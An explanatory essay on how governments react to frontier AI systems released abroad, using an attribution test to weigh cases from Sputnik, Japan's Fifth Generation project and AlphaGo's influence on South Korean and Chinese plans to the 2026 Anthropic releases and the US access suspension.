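# How governments respond to frontier AI released abroad

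## What is a government responding to when an AI system is released abroad?

Governments often act soon after a company in another country shows an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do something earlier systems could not. They announce research programmes, ask the company for access, limit exports, write new rules or open talks with other states. Bursts of this activity followed AlphaGo, a program that beat leading human players at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, in 2026. Some of these measures were reactions to the release. Ministries had already been drafting others for a year or more, and ministers used the release as an occasion to announce them, though officials and journalists tend to describe these as reactions too.

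### Models, compute and access

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. The developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its outputs. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, able to do many kinds of task, that is among the most capable at a given date.

Not everyone uses the term this way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it loosely to mean "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions: some writers add the condition that the model could be dangerous, governments writing statutes prefer a fixed amount of training computation, and a few people think the word is hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids fixed thresholds because the boundary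 moves as the technology does. A moving definition is better for studying government reactions, since foreign ministries are alarmed by a system's lead over everything else at that moment.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run models, and it is often measured in arithmetic operations. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed export controls (legal limits on supplying something to foreigners) on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Compute is also very unevenly spread. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.

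Most frontier models are closed, meaning the company runs the model on its own or rented servers, sells access over the internet, and can stop selling it. With an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can download the weights and run a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In a restricted release, only chosen organisations may use the model. The main example is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 7 April 2026 the company gave eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

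A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic made a hybrid release. It launched Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to a small group of approved users (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The two differ in their safeguards. When software around Fable 5 detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Anthropic routes the request to a weaker model.

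The word "release" needs stretching a little. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for making a trained model available for others to use, study or modify. AlphaGo would then not count, because its developer displayed it in matches and never offered it to the public. Here a release is the moment a developer shows a system to the world, whether or not anyone may use it. (AlphaGo was not a frontier model either. It played Go and did nothing else.)

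| Date | System | Developer | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol in Seoul | DeepMind (UK, owned by Google) | Games to watch, and a scientific paper on the method |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo, against Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China | DeepMind | Games to watch |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI (US) | A free chatbot, without the weights |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | Open weights, and a paper on the training method |
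| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic (US) | Restricted release |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for approved users; Anthropic disabled both on 12 June and restored Fable 5 on 1 July |

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind and make the best open-weight models. Every other country depends to some degree on one group or the other.

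Dependence on foreign suppliers is the reason for "sovereign AI". Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, defines it as a national policy under which domestic actors build, run and control the country's AI, from data and computing infrastructure to models. Hardly any country comes close to that. France, for example, backs a national model developer, Mistral, but Mistral builds its data centres in partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, argue that almost no country can be independent at every layer, from minerals to applications, and therefore treat sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions. A looser definition fits what governments actually fund: AI infrastructure, models or data that a state backs to depend less on foreign suppliers.

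### What a foreign government learns from a release

Most plainly, an AI release abroad shows a government that a capability is possible. Before April 2026 an official could reasonably doubt that a model would find serious flaws in well-tested software without human help. Anthropic then reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of them, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Governments whose own networks run on such software had to assume that others would soon be able to do the same. Anthropic expected many rival companies to have similarly capable models within six to twelve months.

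A release also shows who has the capability, and so who can withhold it. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the order demonstrated a dependency risk that until then had been theoretical.

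A foreign government only sometimes learns how the system works. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its training, while Anthropic published some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found but did not release its weights. Other developers can still learn from a closed model by training their own model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Fable 5's safeguards also cover suspected distillation attempts.

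GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is the best-documented case of how much simply knowing about a result helps others reproduce it. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) traced nine similar models and found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities and the spread of open-source tools sped up imitation, while lack of compute slowed it. According to Rethink Priorities, which published the study, DeepMind produced a better model after seven months, but an equally good model with open weights, from Meta, took 23 months. Knowing that such a model was possible evidently did not make it cheap to build. These were well-funded companies, though, and the study covers developers, so it is only indirect evidence about how a finance ministry behaves.

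In the first weeks, a government also has mostly the developer's own description to go on. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the leading companies need enormous sums from investors, and that they have mixed announcements of marginal improvements with announcements about how dangerous their models might be. A sceptical official in April 2026 had reason to wonder which kind the Mythos announcement was. Later evidence favours the company. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared firms that had the model with Chinese and Russian firms that Anthropic's terms excluded, and found that the firms with access roughly doubled the hidden flaws they removed from their software, relative to the others. But governments had to choose in the spring, and that study did not appear until November.

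### Five kinds of response

Most of what governments then do falls under one of five headings:

- Spending: in 2023 Singapore's government funded SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages, with about $52 million.
- Seeking access: Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.
- Restricting technology: the American order of 12 June 2026 barred foreigners from two models.
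- Regulating at home: the European Union wrote rules for general-purpose models into its AI Act.
- Negotiating: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and further summits followed in Seoul and Paris.

The American order is an unusual entry in this list because Washington was restricting an American model. It is included because restrictions usually come from the country that is ahead in AI, and because other governments can then respond to the restriction as well as to the release. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

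The five also take very different amounts of time. The Commerce Department issued its order three days after the launch of Fable 5, in a letter under a 2018 law. Testing a model takes weeks. Building a supercomputer or passing a statute takes years, so when a government announces one soon after a release, there is reason to suspect that the work began before the release.

### Did the release cause the response?

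Chavez writes that ChatGPT "triggered" a global race to develop generative AI. This common view may well be right about the race as a whole, but a particular policy may have had other causes. Three questions, which make up the attribution test, help to settle whether a release led to a policy: Had officials planned the measure before the release? Is the money new? Did the decision-makers cite the release in records of the decision, such as cabinet papers and treasury memos, rather than in speeches given afterwards?

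To see why the question about money matters, suppose a minister announces a five-year AI programme worth 1,000 million crowns ten weeks after an impressive AI system is released abroad.

| Component | Million crowns | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| National supercomputer | 400 | Parliament approved it two years ago |
| University AI grants | 250 | Renewal at the current 50 million a year |
| Private co-investment | 200 | The minister hopes for it; no company has signed |
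| New research institute | 90 | The ministry asked for it three months before the release |
| Computing vouchers for start-ups | 60 | No trace before the release |

The sums behind the headline add up, but only 150 million, or 15% of the total, is new public money. Of that, only the vouchers, worth 60 million over five years, have no history before the release. The ministry already wanted the institute, but the treasury might have refused to fund it without the scare, in which case the release accounts for that 90 million too. The release therefore led to between 60 and 150 million in new spending, and only the treasury's own papers could narrow that range.

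Real programmes have the same features. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, which began operating in October 2024, cost about $100 million by Chavez's figures. The Danish state paid only 15% of that, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation paid the rest. France spent about $44 million in 2024 on new chips for Jean Zay, a public supercomputer that researchers had already used to train a large language model.

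Timing is a poor guide to whether a policy responds to a release. The United States imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips bound for China on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. If the same controls had come two months later, they would now look like a reaction to ChatGPT. Releases have also become so frequent that nearly every policy comes soon after one. In 2026, Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, Fable 5 on 9 June and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July, so any announcement between early April and mid-October fell within three months after at least one of them.

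Ministers' public statements are not much better as evidence. A dramatic event abroad is a strong argument for money a ministry already wanted, and mentioning it has no downside. A government that prefers to look far-sighted may instead leave the event out. Stated reasons can also be older than the event that seems to prompt them. If a government cited the June 2026 cut-off as its reason for building a national model, it would be giving a reason already in circulation by 2024, when Australia's national science agency suggested that such models might become necessary if foreign ones turned out "too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed".

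A release can explain part of a policy without explaining all of it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the Act, but it could have changed what European lawmakers put into it during the 2023 negotiations. A policy's size, date and content each need checking separately. For recent cases, the documents that would settle the matter are often unavailable because cabinet and treasury papers tend to stay closed for years.

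## What did Sputnik change in American policy, and what made the response possible?

The attribution test works unusually well on Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, because the American government papers of 1957 have been open for decades. The Soviet Union launched the satellite on 4 October 1957. Over the next eleven months, the United States created a military research agency, a civilian space agency and a large federal education programme. "Sputnik moment" has since become a common term for a foreign technical achievement that shocks a government into acting, and commentators have applied it to both AlphaGo and DeepSeek's R1.

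### What Eisenhower already knew

The launch surprised the American public, but not President Dwight Eisenhower. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, traces the warnings he received. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, a CIA official, judged that either country could almost certainly orbit a small satellite within three years. Intelligence analysts concluded in a formal estimate of December 1955 that the Soviet Union could do it by 1958, and in another of March 1957 that it could do it that year, though the agency could not give a date. CIA authors have an interest in rebutting the old charge of an intelligence failure, but the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) support their account. Six days after the launch Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told the council that the launch had not been a surprise.

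Eisenhower also had a satellite programme. Both governments had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific collaboration that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In autumn 1955 his administration had to choose between two rockets. The Army offered one based on its existing Redstone missile. The Navy offered Vanguard, which was only partly designed and would take a year longer. Officials picked Vanguard because it carried better instruments, kept missile technology secret and would not slow the missile programme. They also hoped that a peaceful scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries in space, which American spy satellites would later need.

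CIA officials kept warning that whoever launched the first satellite would gain great prestige. Ryan and Keeley show that Eisenhower had heard this argument many times and gave it little weight. He foresaw the satellite, but according to NASA, which Congress later created, the amount of public concern surprised his administration.

### From the launch to the Education Act

When a reporter asked on 9 October what the country was going to do, Eisenhower replied that the satellite and Soviet missiles were "related only indirectly" (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*). This reassured few people, since the rocket that carried Sputnik was an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union had tested in August. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon". Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes suggesting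 that the Soviet Union was not far ahead, but he could not use this evidence, the best he had, because he was keeping the flights secret.

The next day Eisenhower told the National Security Council that officials facing Congress and the press should stand by the existing programme and say that "we have a plan". Arthur Larson, who ran the government's information agency, asked whether the United States should try to win the next big contest, perhaps a manned satellite or a trip to the moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not try to beat the Russians at everything.

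Eisenhower had already begun to hedge. According to NASA's history of its origins, he asked the defence secretary on 8 October to have the Army prepare a rocket for a satellite launch. The minutes of 10 October do not mention this request. The third question of the attribution test gives decision records more weight than speeches, but these minutes call for caution because they are partly instructions on what to say in speeches.

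The order did not reach the Army's rocket team until 8 November. By then the Soviet Union had launched a second satellite, weighing half a tonne and carrying a dog, and Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was preparing hearings on American missiles and satellites. On 6 December Vanguard failed on live television. The Army's rocket put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit on 31 January 1958.

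The lasting measures came after that. In February the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run military space research. On 29 July Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA, and on 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act.

The public may have been less frightened than these events suggest. Samuel Lubell, a political analyst who studied opinion at the time, found no sign of panic among ordinary Americans. Most of the alarm that drove legislation seems to have come from Congress, newspapers and the armed forces, which all had their own reasons to encourage it.

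### What Sputnik caused

Explorer 1 is the simplest case. The Army had proposed a satellite in 1955 and had most of the hardware, so Sputnik changed whether and when the Army was allowed to launch one, but did not produce a new capability.

ARPA was a new institution with many old projects. Neil McElroy, who became defence secretary that October, wanted one agency to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from running rival space programmes, and its early work consisted largely of projects that the services had already begun. It would be hard to explain the timing without Sputnik. (The agency, later renamed DARPA, went on to fund much of America's early AI research.)

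NASA also had a predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, founded in 1915, which supplied most of its first staff and laboratories. American Spacecraft, a history of NASA's early programmes, notes that space science and military space work were established fields before the Space Act passed. Sputnik led the government to put them under a civilian agency with wide powers to hire contractors.

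Most of the money came later, after a second Soviet success and a change of president, so Sputnik alone does not account for the Apollo moon programme. NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it took 4.4% of all federal spending. President John F. Kennedy promised on 25 May 1961 to land a man on the moon before the decade was out, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. Eisenhower had heard a suggestion to go to the moon within a week of Sputnik and turned it down, and he later called Kennedy's goal a stunt.

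The Education Act has the longest history of all. On the day of Sputnik's first orbits, Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, sent a memo to his chairman, Lister Hill. He reminded Hill that the Senate had passed federal education funding in each of the last three Congresses and that every bill had died in the House, according to a Senate history page that STS Infrastructures quotes. McClure then suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure, and Hill and Representative Carl Elliott put "National Defense" in its name, as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center recounts. Elliott was travelling to hold education hearings when the news came. "This is our chance to do something," he said, as a colleague recalls in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*.

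Eisenhower's officials were already working on the same problems before Sputnik. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* argues that the familiar story, which starts with Sputnik and ends with the Act, has overshadowed this earlier work. The Act therefore fails the test's first question, because the planning predated Sputnik, but passes the second, because it brought new money. It ran for four years and eventually put more than a billion dollars into education, mainly through student loans and grants for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters had wanted federal aid for a decade but lacked the votes in the House. Sputnik won them those votes, though Congress narrowed the bill by removing scholarships and leaving only loans for students.

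The United States could respond this quickly because it built on what it already had. The Army had a rocket, the aeronautics committee had laboratories, Hill and Elliott had years of practice at drafting education bills, and aircraft and electronics companies could take on large contracts. Employment at NASA's contractors rose from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Without this existing capacity, the same laws could have taken many years to produce results.

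### Did the space race pay for itself?

Advocates of large public research programmes often cite the space race as proof that such spending makes the whole economy more productive. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested this claim on American manufacturing between 1947 and 1992. The effect is hard to isolate because NASA sought contractors that were already strong in useful technologies, and those firms might have grown anyway.

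Kantor and Whalley avoided this problem by using declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. Soviet engineers did not choose technologies according to which American companies had good prospects, so the reports give an independent list of what spaceflight required. Kantor and Whalley compared the technical terms in the reports with those in American patents from before 1958, and scored every industry in every county by how similar its patents were. They classed those above the median as highly space-capable. *Moonshot*, their earlier working paper (2023), gives the fullest account of the method and covers 86 urban counties, 19 industries and ten manufacturing censuses.

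The estimate comes from a triple difference, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that after 1958 the two space industries, transport equipment and electronics, grow by 90% where they had high scores and 50% where they had low ones, while other industries grow by 45% and 40% respectively. The gap is 40 points in the space industries and 5 points in the others, so the estimated effect of the space race is 35 points. Subtracting the second gap removes any general advantage of having had the kind of patents that earned a high score. The estimate would be misleading if the high-scoring space industries had been pulling ahead before Sputnik, but the 1947 and 1954 censuses show no such trend.

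At the firms NASA paid, employment, capital and value added (output minus the cost of materials) rose by 35% to 50% relative to the comparison group, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). Productivity did not rise, and the working paper's estimate of the effect on it is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other industries in the same county did not gain measurably, and neither did neighbouring counties. Inventors moved towards the space industries' locations, but too few moved for the national effect to differ much from the local one.

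Kantor and Whalley put the fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each dollar of government spending, at about 0.3. The usual figure for government spending is 0.6 to 0.8, according to Florida State University, where Kantor teaches. Their working paper had given a multiplier of 1.6, close to its benchmark for ordinary spending, and a yearly social return of 77%. Both figures still circulate, but the published article replaced the 1.6, and the 77% rests on the same draft estimates. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s. Kantor says this is because the moon programme "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped them up, but added little new knowledge.

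The study measures contracts with manufacturers and leaves out research at universities and in NASA's own centres, where more of the basic science may have happened. It also compares places with one another, so it would not detect a benefit that reached every county equally. The working paper describes its estimates of spillovers as probably a lower bound.

The programme could still have been worthwhile with a multiplier of 0.3. Whalley suggests judging the spending by how much the country valued sending someone to the moon and bringing him back. Kantor says that the geopolitical benefits "were real", but the study does not measure them, so it offers no evidence that the landing won America any allies. It also has no bearing on spy satellites, which the Air Force and the CIA developed outside NASA. It does weaken the argument that the economic side effects of a race will repay its cost even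 if the race turns out not to matter.

### The Fifth Generation scare

Governments first reacted this way to a foreign AI effort in the 1980s, out of fear of Japan. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers at an international conference in Tokyo. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and successive kinds of chip. The new machines would use many processors in parallel to draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts, and people would talk to them in ordinary language. The ministry opened a research institute in 1982 and gave it ten years to develop them.

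Foreigners took the plan seriously because Japanese companies had just won much of the world market for memory chips. In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a widely read book, *The Fifth Generation*, that Japan could come to dominate computing, and three large programmes followed.

| Programme | Start and planned length | Money | Aims | Outcome |
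|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982, ten years | About ¥54 billion, or some $400 million | Parallel computers for logical reasoning; use of ordinary language | Working prototypes with hundreds of processors, and no commercial success |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | 1983, ten years | About $1 billion | A driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, a system for naval battle management | No general machine intelligence; advances in parallel computing and robot vehicles |
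| Alvey, Britain | 1983, five years | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | Chips, software engineering, expert systems, human–computer interfaces | Closer ties between universities and companies, and little commercial gain |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984, five years for the first phase | 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's forerunner), half from the Community | Joint research in microelectronics, software and office and factory automation | Lasting cross-border collaboration, while European computer makers kept losing ground |

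Of the three responses, Alvey looks most like a direct reaction to Japan's plans. British officials came back from Tokyo worried, the government appointed a committee in 1982 under John Alvey of British Telecom, and ministers approved a programme the next year. The European Commission had been pressing for a common policy on information technology since 1979, so Japan's plans helped an existing campaign. In Washington, Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted a big expansion for technical reasons. His director, Robert Cooper, found that the Japanese threat was a good way to sell it to Congress, much as McClure had used Sputnik to win support for education in 1957.

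The feared Japanese lead never appeared. The institute's special-purpose machines worked, but cheap general-purpose computers were improving so fast that few customers had reason to buy them. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. Later progress in AI came mostly from neural networks, which learn from examples, and very little from the project's approach of programming computers with facts and rules of logic. Japan's rivals had partly relied on the same approach. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, Britain's main computer maker and a participant in Alvey.

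Eisenhower's critics were responding to a Soviet satellite already in orbit, whereas the later scare over Japan was about what was, in 1982, still a plan. Governments had to guess whether it would work, and they based their guesses more on Japanese industry's recent record than on anything in the laboratory. Their responses still had some value. Money from Strategic Computing, for example, supported robot-vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University that contributed to later work on self-driving cars. But these benefits came from funding computer science and would have been the same if Japan had never held its conference.

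### How an AI release differs from Sputnik

A hostile state built Sputnik, and American intelligence had been watching that state's rockets for years. Companies build most frontier AI models. A foreign government may have had no warning of a release, but it can ask the company for access, as many did in 2026. In 1957 the Soviet Union offered to carry American instruments on one of its satellites. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the National Security Council that the Pentagon was inclined to find a good reason to refuse. He thought the American instruments were better and that the United States would lose more than it gained. Few governments today could make that claim about their own AI models. The home state can also still influence a privately owned model, as the American order of June 2026 showed.

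Radio operators around the world could hear Sputnik beep, and many listeners wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had a missile force ready for use. Kennedy was still campaigning against a supposed "missile gap" in 1960, when the United States was ahead. AlphaGo's matches and ChatGPT were just as public, and anyone could check claims about ChatGPT by using it. A restricted release such as Claude Mythos Preview is even easier to misjudge than Sputnik, because most governments cannot test the model themselves.

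The comparison between Sputnik and frontier AI is weakest on copying. The United States matched Sputnik in 119 days because it already had a suitable rocket in storage, and the Soviet success gave it no help with the engineering. Open weights and distillation give foreign AI developers real help, though the comparison still holds better for building an equally good model from scratch.

The economic case may also differ, because firms can use a frontier model directly, to write software or search contracts, and had no such use for Sputnik. In the interview with the American Economic Association, Whalley describes AI as a general-purpose technology, whose benefits tend to grow as firms learn to use it. He and Kantor looked for such delayed gains from the space race and did not find them. Their multiplier is therefore a good reason to distrust promises about spillovers, but it is a poor forecast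 of what an AI programme would return.

The moon race also had an end. Kennedy set a task and a deadline, Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon in July 1969, and nobody could seriously dispute who had won. NASA's spending peaked in the mid-1960s, when most of the hardware was under construction, and had fallen by more than half by the mid-1970s. Catching up in AI has no comparable end point, because the leader keeps releasing better models. A ministry can set its own target, as Japan's did in 1982 when it aimed for at least 100 million logical inferences a second. Its prototypes had roughly reached that speed by 1992, but by then hardly anyone outside the project was still pursuing that goal.

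## Did AlphaGo cause the AI plans of South Korea and China?

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, then one of the strongest Go players, four games to one. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced it would spend 1 trillion won on AI. Sixteen months later, China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many accounts trace both decisions to the match. The South Korean case is easier to check, because a researcher at a state institute worked out how much of the money was new.

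### Why losing at Go mattered

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, largely by examining enormous numbers of possible continuations. That approach fails in Go because a player often has more than 200 legal moves and even professionals find it hard to judge who is ahead in mid-game. DeepMind trained a neural network on records of human games to suggest a few plausible moves, then improved it by having the program play against itself. A second network estimated each side's chance of winning. AlphaGo could then look ahead along only a few promising lines, which Fortune (2016) called a "much more human" way to act.

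Specialists had some warning, because DeepMind had revealed in January that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Most professionals still expected Lee Sedol to win easily. Lee expected this too, according to Hyung Gu Lynn, who described the shock in Go circles when AlphaGo led 2–0.

Go originated in China more than two thousand years ago, and China, South Korea and Japan all have professional players with a public following. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* repeats a South Korean newspaper Go correspondent's description of a gloomy night on which "many people drank alcohol". Lee Sedol later retired (Park, 2026, *If AI can find the answers, what's left for us*). Officials in Seoul and Beijing could also take a win by a Google-owned company as a sign of how far ahead the West was.

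### South Korea's trillion won

According to CSET, President Park Geun-hye spoke of an "AlphaGo shock". On 17 March 2016, her government promised 1 trillion won (about $840 million at the time) for AI by 2020. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that companies would found a new research centre, that the government would pay for its main projects, and that the science ministry wanted it to be a "pivot" for the country's AI research.

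The government had already budgeted 135.2 billion won for AI research in 2016. Subtracting that from the trillion won leaves 864.8 billion for the next four years. Spread evenly, that would be about 216 billion a year, 60% more than in 2016.

Even this overstates the effect of the match, because AI spending would probably have grown anyway. The best estimate comes from Lee Dong-wook (이동욱), who worked at the state institute that evaluates research spending, in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper on where the government should invest in AI. Starting from the 2016 budget, he projected that spending would rise gradually to 166.4 billion won in 2020 and total 744.1 billion over the five years. That left about 260 billion of the trillion won, roughly a quarter, as additional money.

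Lee Dong-wook's figure of 260 billion is a projection, and a government can spend less than it promised. The 2017 budget suggests that funding did increase. South Korea raised its AI research budget by 47% that year, according to Intralink's *Artificial Intelligence South Korea* (2018), a report for Britain's trade department. Lee's projection had implied a rise of only 5%, but the two figures probably cover different sets of projects, so the comparison is rough.

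The definition of AI was loose. More than a third of the 2016 budget, 47.6 billion won, went to brain science and brain engineering. Machine learning, the approach behind AlphaGo, received 2.9 billion won, about 2%, although the experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed ranked it the most important core technology. Lee also reported that ministries and companies were competing hard for the new funds, and that some were presenting existing projects as AI. In August 2016 the government announced a further AI project worth 768 billion won. Some work may have counted towards both totals.

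South Korea had serious AI projects before the AlphaGo match. Exobrain, a state-funded attempt to build a Korean equivalent of IBM's question-answering system Watson, began in about 2013, and Deep View, a computer vision project, began in 2014. The government planned to spend about £74 million on each. (Exobrain beat four human champions on a television quiz in November 2016.) ETNews reported that in May 2016 a committee under the prime minister adopted a technology strategy with a 2018 target for commercialising language and vision systems. The two projects already covered those fields.

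Kim Byung-woon (김병운) (2016), in *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언*, also proposed a national AI policy covering long-term research, laws and training. Kim worked at the state-funded laboratory that ran Exobrain. He submitted the paper on 15 February, three weeks before the first game, so he cannot have been reacting to Lee Sedol's defeat. He may still have had AlphaGo in mind, because its result against Fan Hui was already public.

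South Korea had another foreign prompt in January 2016, when the World Economic Forum made the "fourth industrial revolution", a catch-all for AI, robotics and connected devices, the theme of its Davos meeting. The country's wider plan of December 2016 has that phrase in its title. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, observe that it was the AlphaGo match that spread such terms to the general public.

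On the attribution test, officials and researchers had prepared much of the plan's content before the match, and about a quarter of the money was new. The question about decision records is harder to settle without the cabinet papers, but Lee Dong-wook, who was close to the budget process, wrote that the government drew up the strategy because the match had raised public interest in AI. The timing also points to the match. The government announced the plan eight days after the first game, which was enough time to group existing projects under one heading and choose a round funding total, but hardly enough to design a five-year research programme.

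The planned centre was launched in October 2016, according to a chronology by SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute. Samsung, LG, Hyundai Motor and three other companies had agreed to contribute about 3 billion won each, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*. A seventh had apparently joined by May, based on the count in a trade bulletin from Wisconsin's economic development agency (WEDC, 2016). The centre does not seem to have played a central role since. BounceWatch's directory entry *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)* lists it as a start-up with 14 employees that works on financial AI and virtual characters. An undated commercial listing is weak evidence, but a national research hub would be unlikely to be listed that way.

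The trillion won is hard to trace after 2017. Park Geun-hye lost office that March in a corruption scandal, and her successor, Moon Jae-in, made AI part of his own programme for the fourth industrial revolution. His government's main AI document, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), came more than three years after the match. In 2018 Intralink was still citing an official estimate that South Korea's AI technology was 2.6 years behind the leading countries'. South Korea's current project to build its own frontier models is a separate, later effort.

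### What China had planned before and after the match

China's plan took much longer to write, so there were more opportunities for other influences.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, proposes a state-funded "China Brain" project. The government starts Internet Plus, a policy for spreading digital technology through the economy |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
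| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| July 2016 | Central authorities approve the drafting of a national AI plan |
| August 2016 | The government's science plan includes 15 "megaprojects" to 2030, and AI is not one of them |
| October–December 2016 | The Obama administration publishes three reports on AI |
| February or May 2017 | AI becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
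| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council, China's cabinet, completes the New Generation AI Development Plan, and publishes it on 20 July |

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, popularised the strongest version of the AlphaGo story in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" and pointed out that China's national AI plan followed less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat.

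The Ke Jie match cannot have prompted the plan, because officials had been working on it since the previous summer. The State Council finished the text six weeks after the last game. Sources differ on when AI joined the list of megaprojects, which brings substantial funding. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) dates this to February 2017, before the match. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, writes in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* that the science ministry announced the decision in May. The match worried the authorities enough that they stopped Chinese media from covering it. Ding suggests that they may have wanted to spare national pride.

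A link to the Lee Sedol match is more plausible. Two professors who advised on the plan told the New York Times that the match had been a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately. Ding repeats this account without naming them. The professors were well placed to know, and the approval to start drafting came only four months after the match. But they spoke after the plan had appeared, when AlphaGo was already a simple way to explain it, and nobody outside the government can check their recollection against the government's papers.

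Parts of China's armed forces certainly reacted. In April 2016, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and officers of the Central Military Commission took part in a workshop on the match and its implications for military command. The workshop's title names AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which is about as clear a link as the public record offers, but a workshop is a much smaller commitment than a national plan.

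### Lobbying, ministries and the American example

The best evidence against a sudden conversion is the omission of AI from the megaprojects in August 2016. If the match had persuaded the whole leadership that AI was a national emergency, AI would probably have been on a list of the country's 15 most important research efforts five months later. Officials had probably settled most of that list before March, so top leaders may still have changed their minds, but the omission suggests that any such change took a while to reach the rest of the government.

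Companies had been pressing for state support before the match. Baidu opened a deep learning institute in 2013, and in 2015 Baidu's Robin Li used his seat on a national advisory body to propose "China Brain". He asked the state to invest heavily in open platforms that companies would build, and said he would welcome military funding. Kania notes that the final plan resembles his proposal. Baidu benefited from the policy in 2017, when the government put it in charge of a national deep learning laboratory and the national platform for self-driving vehicles.

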